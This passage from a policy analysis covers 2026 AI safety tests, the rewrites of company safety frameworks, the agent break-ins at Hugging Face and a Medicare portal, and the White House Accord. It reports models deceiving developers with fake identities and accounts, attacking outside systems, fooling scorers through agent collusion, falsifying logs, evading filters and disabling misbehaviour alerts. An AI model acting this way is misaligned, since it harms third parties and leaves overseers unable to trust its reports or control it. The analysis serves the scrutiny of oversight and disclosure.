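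Astra invented false identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The table lists this result alongside those of four of OpenAI's own tests, which also ran without the full set of safeguards.

| Tester | Situation | What counts as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
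| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | An automated reviewer has just blocked an action | Trying to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI | The model meets a warning or a denial of access | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | A very hard hacking task with an unauthorised shortcut nearby | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Replayed coding tasks from its own staff | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
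| AISI | A hard hacking task with the internet apparently open | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results are compatible. OpenAI's hacking test offered two planted shortcuts, and OpenAI warns in the card that a score of zero on it is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's test gave the model a simulated internet and more room to improvise. Astra may well be better than Sol at obeying a clear refusal and worse at recognising an unstated limit.

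The card supports this reading. Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different sets of runs, so they should not be compared. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but the model still attacked strangers' software in a few runs, so it needs safeguards besides instructions.

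Astra often requested permission first, which neither Sol nor the older GPT-5.5 ever did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. It also frequently assessed whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI could not rule out that Astra attacked only because it had identified the environment as simulated, which would make the results much weaker evidence about real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

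OpenAI disclosed all of this. It left AISI's results out of the seven-point overview but gave them their own section in the full card, published the same day. It also reported in both documents that Astra had become harder to monitor. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and Astra has more control over that text than Sol did. Transformer drew largely on OpenAI's disclosures for its highly critical article about the launch. Still, anyone who read only the overview would have seen the ranking from OpenAI's tests but not the one from AISI's.

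On the six-level scale, OpenAI's own results are at level 1. The work by Apollo and AISI comes closest to level 3, because OpenAI gave them access to the model before release. But their work was limited for an audit. Apollo's three days are well short of the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues describe for even the lowest level of assurance.

Developers sometimes rate the risks of their own systems at least as high as outside testers do. OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, saying that Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The security firm Irregular also considered Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, but in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* it reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

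In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

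Irregular and AISI both tested GPT-6 Astra, so the difference between their findings probably comes from the targets, the starting access and the time allowed. Time alone could have changed the result. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator who stopped each run after a day would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures.

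## Company safety policies and the promise to pause

Safety tests protect people only if developers act on the results, and safety frameworks are meant to set out in advance how they will act. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

### How a safety framework works

A framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, the safety measures that a model above the threshold requires, and a decision about what to do if those measures are missing. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

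To test for this, Anthropic asked how much more such people could achieve with the model than with what was online in 2023, given funding and up to a year. It tested versions of the model without safety training, because a thief or a skilled user might get around it. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well short of the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

A model over the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures. These included defences against persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to keep the weights from criminals, terrorists and most other hackers. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5–10% of its staff. If the measures were not ready, the company could substitute something equally protective, such as blocking certain answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training of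 any model at least as capable until the security was in place. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the measures were good enough.

Safety frameworks spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company would name the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable. If it could not keep risks below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. This commitment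 is about as strong as a voluntary promise can be, although the companies set the thresholds themselves.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on several aspects of safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and a panel of outside experts awards the grades. For safety frameworks, which the panel judged on four indicators, the companies received one B−, one C+, one C, one C−, one D, two D−s and two Fs. The average is 1.2, or a D, on the index's numerical scale, where a B− is worth 2.7 and an F is worth 0.

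Anthropic scored highest overall with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both Cs), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, although xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The grades also depend on expert judgement, and eWeek notes that they do not certify how safely any model performs. A company that ignored its strict policy could get a better grade than one with good habits and a vague policy. Still, reviewers can see when a policy changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments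 to pause.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's case is the easiest to follow because the company keeps its old policies online. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a company statement from around the time of the first policy, calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of that policy.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It also rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models would make a dangerous model of its own acceptable, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would invoke it only in consultation with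 governments.

By May 2025, Anthropic had used a footnote in its policy to reverse its position on competitors. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safety measures and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The reversal does not appear in Anthropic's change log, which describes the most notable revisions.

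Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the question of competitors, previously addressed in a footnote, central to the policy.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If safety measures are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equally protective interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of similar ones | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
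| If a competitor is careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own requirements, with conditions | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Measures for much more dangerous models | Define each level before training models at the level below | Define them before training or releasing such a model | Recommend them to the whole industry |

Both situations involve what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence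 that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

Neither situation can apply if even one reckless competitor is close behind. The 2023 policy made a pause the default, which Anthropic could avoid only in an emergency. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, which it concedes it will often lack. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its change log, though it would have that freedom without any policy.

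The practical difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself is clearest for novel biological weapons. It recommends that the industry protect models that could help create these weapons well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of misuse.

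### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these tests do not show that the risk is high either. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company may be unable to take some of the measures that future models would need. For example, RAND considers its fifth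 security level, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the old requirements in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He thinks such a pause would probably have looked like a false alarm while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. He also argues that rigid promises can lead staff to meet the letter of a requirement at the expense of more useful safety work.

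Karnofsky says the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text offers little support for that claim, because its emergency exception was far narrower and it specifically ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse. He does accept that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

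The old policy did change the company's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky believes that its defences against jailbreaks would be weaker without the policy, which gave researchers a reason to build better filters and other departments a reason to put up with them. Anthropic says the burden was reasonable. It therefore kept its promise while doing so was manageable, and rewrote it before it could require a pause of years.

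### Risk Reports and outside review

Version 3.0 replaced the old commitments with Risk Reports. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. It must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's own experts write the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must also approve the report.

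External review is the most promising part of the new policy. Reviewers receive an almost complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, including any disagreement with what Anthropic withheld from the public. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not get all their income from companies like it. This goes well beyond self-reporting and puts the review at level 3 on the six-level scale.

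Anthropic has to commission a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also significantly redacted. The company decides whether the model is highly capable, and its executives, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions are significant. In February 2026 none of its models required a review, though it was running pilot reviews. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, so their comments can embarrass the company but can't stop it. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to choose friendly ones.

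### What it means that a company can rewrite its own rule

A company that expects to break a rule can change the rule first, which leaves no breach to detect. The earlier calculation of whether a company will keep its promise left this out because it assumed that the promise stays the same. Changing the rule brings a few weeks of bad publicity. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company notifies outsiders of changes, but they can't vote on them.

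Anthropic had already adjusted its rules after breaking them in small ways. In 2023 it promised to test for danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level, so a model just below the warning point could reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level before its next test. A year later Anthropic reported that some of its tests had not been designed to establish this margin, and it dropped the figure because the science could not support it. It had also finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months.

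Three days is trivial, and outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. Both changes may have been sensible, and legislatures loosen bad rules too. But a chemical plant cannot extend its own inspection deadline after missing it.

Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within their own thresholds. Anthropic could reply that signatories were free to set and revise those thresholds, but that would mean the promise was weaker than it sounded.

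Other companies' policies contain similar exceptions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, say publicly that it is relaxing them, judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these because it depends on a release that outsiders can see and sets a minimum level of protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

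These clauses all respond to a real problem, and Anthropic itself proposes a solution that is not voluntary. It recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Company frameworks may help bring about such oversight. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

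### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training, though no known law required it to. Six months earlier, Transformer had titled its article on the February rewrite "The end of voluntary pauses".

In early August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it stopped internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This is close to how a safety framework should work, because the company stopped work that lacked some precautions when it could not exclude a dangerous capability.

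After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

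OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. This wording does not make clear whether training without tools could continue. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said only that it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

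Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 that month, so shelving the model meant losing time against a close competitor. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety without a legal order.

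The pauses are weaker evidence that frameworks make companies stop in time. Except for the early August restrictions and the shelved release, they followed incidents. The pauses whose lengths are known lasted weeks, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy to avoid one that might have lasted years.

Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether it had stopped training. A cloud supplier can see that its chips are busy, but it can't readily tell whether they are running the kind of training that was paused or a kind that was still allowed. The public accounts of the training pauses come mainly from the companies, which puts them at level 1. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. By December AISI had published test results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had either resumed training by then or finished most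 of that model's training before the pause.

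## The 2026 agent incidents and who reported them

In 2026, several developers' AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. These break-ins tested self-reporting in practice, because each developer had to notice what its agents had done and then decide whom to tell and when.

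### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI gives the dates in a technical report from 26 August. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, after hearing about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

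These dates fit the account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose unnamed sources say OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the 19 July alert, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. A reader of the announcement alone could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. The fuller sequence of events came out five weeks later.

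Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet when they should not have had access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some changes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

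OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says that in early July the managers responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much the communication mattered. One team had this information in May, but six weeks later it had not reached the people who needed it.

### The Medicare portal

The other well-documented case did far less damage but took much longer to come out. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.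 Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after that internal record. (By Australian clocks the breach happened early on 19 June, which makes it 83 days.)

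OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia first looked at it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay but also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

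Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it was better to share partial information. Asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

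Checking the facts is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few days, but less so for one of four weeks. Services Australia had its own records of what happened on the portal, so it could have helped establish the facts. It could also have fixed the vulnerability sooner. The portal was still vulnerable when the agency's staff confirmed the problem on 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI recorded the breach.

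OpenAI has reported other incidents faster. On 6 July, one day after discovering that its server had been compromised, it told the maker of the server's software about a flaw. It contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials. Software companies have long-standing practices for reporting flaws to one another, but OpenAI had no settled procedure for telling a foreign government that an agent had broken into that government's website. Kwon told the hearing that the company had been trying to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and had reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

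### How long each disclosure took

Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Day counts in the table begin at the start of each incident.

| Case | Incident | Developer knew | Developer told the victim | First public disclosure | Sources for the dates |
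| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days) | OpenAI for all dates |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September (84 days) | 24 September, by the prime minister (98 days) | The Straits Times for the incident and the notice, Information Age for 12 August, Cyprus Mail for the public disclosure |
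| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July, by Anthropic (91–120 days after the earliest) | Anadolu Agency for both dates |

Meta made its own disclosures in August. Google publicly confirmed a May case in September, three to five months later and only after a press report.

In both OpenAI cases, the victim's side told the public first, though Australia knew about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI had told it. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself, and its disclosure was also by far the fastest.

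### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face case. Two employees of the nonprofit METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The company's report was 37 pages long and theirs was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

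OpenAI mainly reconstructed which systems the agents reached and how the company responded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, focused on how the agents behaved and why. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

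The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In July OpenAI had said the models were trying to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to help the group. This behaviour is more worrying than fixation on an answer key and calls for different changes to training.

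In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries about what they had done. Every example Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A company relies on these transcripts to reconstruct an incident, so its self-report could be inaccurate even if made in good faith.

### What METR could see, and who decided

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They say the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise much of their report. OpenAI could have stopped after the planned two days and still said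 that independent experts had investigated.

They also checked for missing transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The check was sensible, although both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

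The investigators interviewed nine researchers, but could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, because three people could not read that many transcripts in six days. Sol was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in its analysis and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

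OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. Several other subjects were out of scope:

- the warning signs in May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the agents had got into Hugging Face
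- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general terms of the work. The investigators were free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, except where noted. One noted cut covered how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

This was a fairly brief level 3 check on the six-level scale. It greatly improved the public account of what the agents did but did much less to verify what OpenAI knew and when, which matters more for self-reporting. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm the claims in it. Hugging Face could contradict OpenAI about their contacts on 17 and 20 July, but the public has only OpenAI's word for the alerts in June and early July. Outsiders also have not checked OpenAI's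 claim that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

In its August report, OpenAI called the Hugging Face case "an outlier scenario". OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach two weeks earlier, and Australia did not yet know about it. The description may be fair, because the two cases were very different in scale, but the investigators had no mandate to test whether the Hugging Face case was part of a broader pattern.

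Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI gave them an unusual amount of material, but METR wants later investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

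### Not noticing, not telling and telling late

A developer cannot report a breach it doesn't know about, and this was the main problem in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had several alerts but did not understand what they meant. It learned of the Medicare breach up to 55 days after it happened. Better monitoring might have helped during those weeks, but stricter reporting duties would not have, since the company did not yet know about the breach.

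Knowing about an incident and not disclosing it is a different failure. Google's case comes closest, since the public learned of it from the press. But Google could have told the victim privately, so its late public confirmation does not prove that it failed to do so.

Late reporting accounts for the last 29 days of the Medicare delay. It is the easiest of the three failures to fix with a rule, and the 48 hours in New South Wales suggest OpenAI can meet a much shorter deadline. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said at the Sydney hearing they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which the Australian government was considering.

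### Disclosures that nobody forced

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. A company that cared only about money would have kept quiet, because the chance of detection was low and disclosure was bound to be embarrassing. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the breach anyway, though it did so late. It then faced a parliamentary inquiry and calls for legal action.

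OpenAI has volunteered other cases too. In September it published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it revealed that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts from a system that monitors models for misbehaviour. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside victims and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. With no victim to come forward, the public would probably never have heard about the incident if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

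But much of this openness followed a discovery by someone else. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after that attack for similar break-ins at Australian government sites, and told the hearing it had found none. If Hugging Face had been less vigilant, OpenAI might have started its review later or searched less thoroughly. The operators of the outdated Medicare portal noticed nothing, and organisations like that depend almost entirely on the developer to tell them about a breach.

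### The incidents nobody can count

The table can include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and most known cases have not been made public. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, far more than it had described publicly.

A simple calculation shows how misleading a count of public cases can be. Let d be the chance that the developer notices an incident, t the chance that it then discloses it, and v the chance that the victim or someone else discovers and publicises it. If these are independent, the share of incidents that becomes public is

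1 − (1 − dt)(1 − v).

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 50%, t is 80% and v is 10%. The public then hears about 46 of every 100 incidents. If the developer searches its old records and raises d to 90%, the public hears about 75. Reported incidents rise by more than 60%, even though the agents behave no worse. In practice the three chances are not independent, since Hugging Face's discovery prompted OpenAI to search harder. Nobody knows the real values, so nobody can calculate the true total from the public cases.

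The number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank developers. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated chips, so it was likely to find more incidents than a company that had barely looked. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have well-behaved agents, poor records or a cautious legal department, and outsiders cannot tell which.

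## The 2026 White House Accord and auditors chosen by the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to let outsiders check their safety measures. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

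The first draft came from the industry. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the big developers could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives.

### What the companies agreed to

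The main text fits on one page. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems
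- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The wording on hacking followed disclosures by three signatories about their own models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Including training improves on the 2023 commitments, whose testing and reporting promises did not cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

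The Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no named auditor. According to National Law Review, it also has no qualifications for auditors, no definition of independence, no testing method and no duty to publish the results. If an audit isn't published, outsiders have only the company's own report that it took place. The board committee's powers are also unclear. It could read a damning audit, accept management's assurance that a fix was coming, and let the release go ahead.

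The Accord also doesn't cover every major AI company. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Only four of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023 signed the Accord, though xAI, which was not one of the seven, also signed.

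### The deadlines

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the Accord. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification of incidents, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

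On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

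A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against, which is an odd order. The standards are also internal, so each company can write its own. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the board committee may meet as soon as 31 days later. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks, so at best the committee could have the results of a quick audit.

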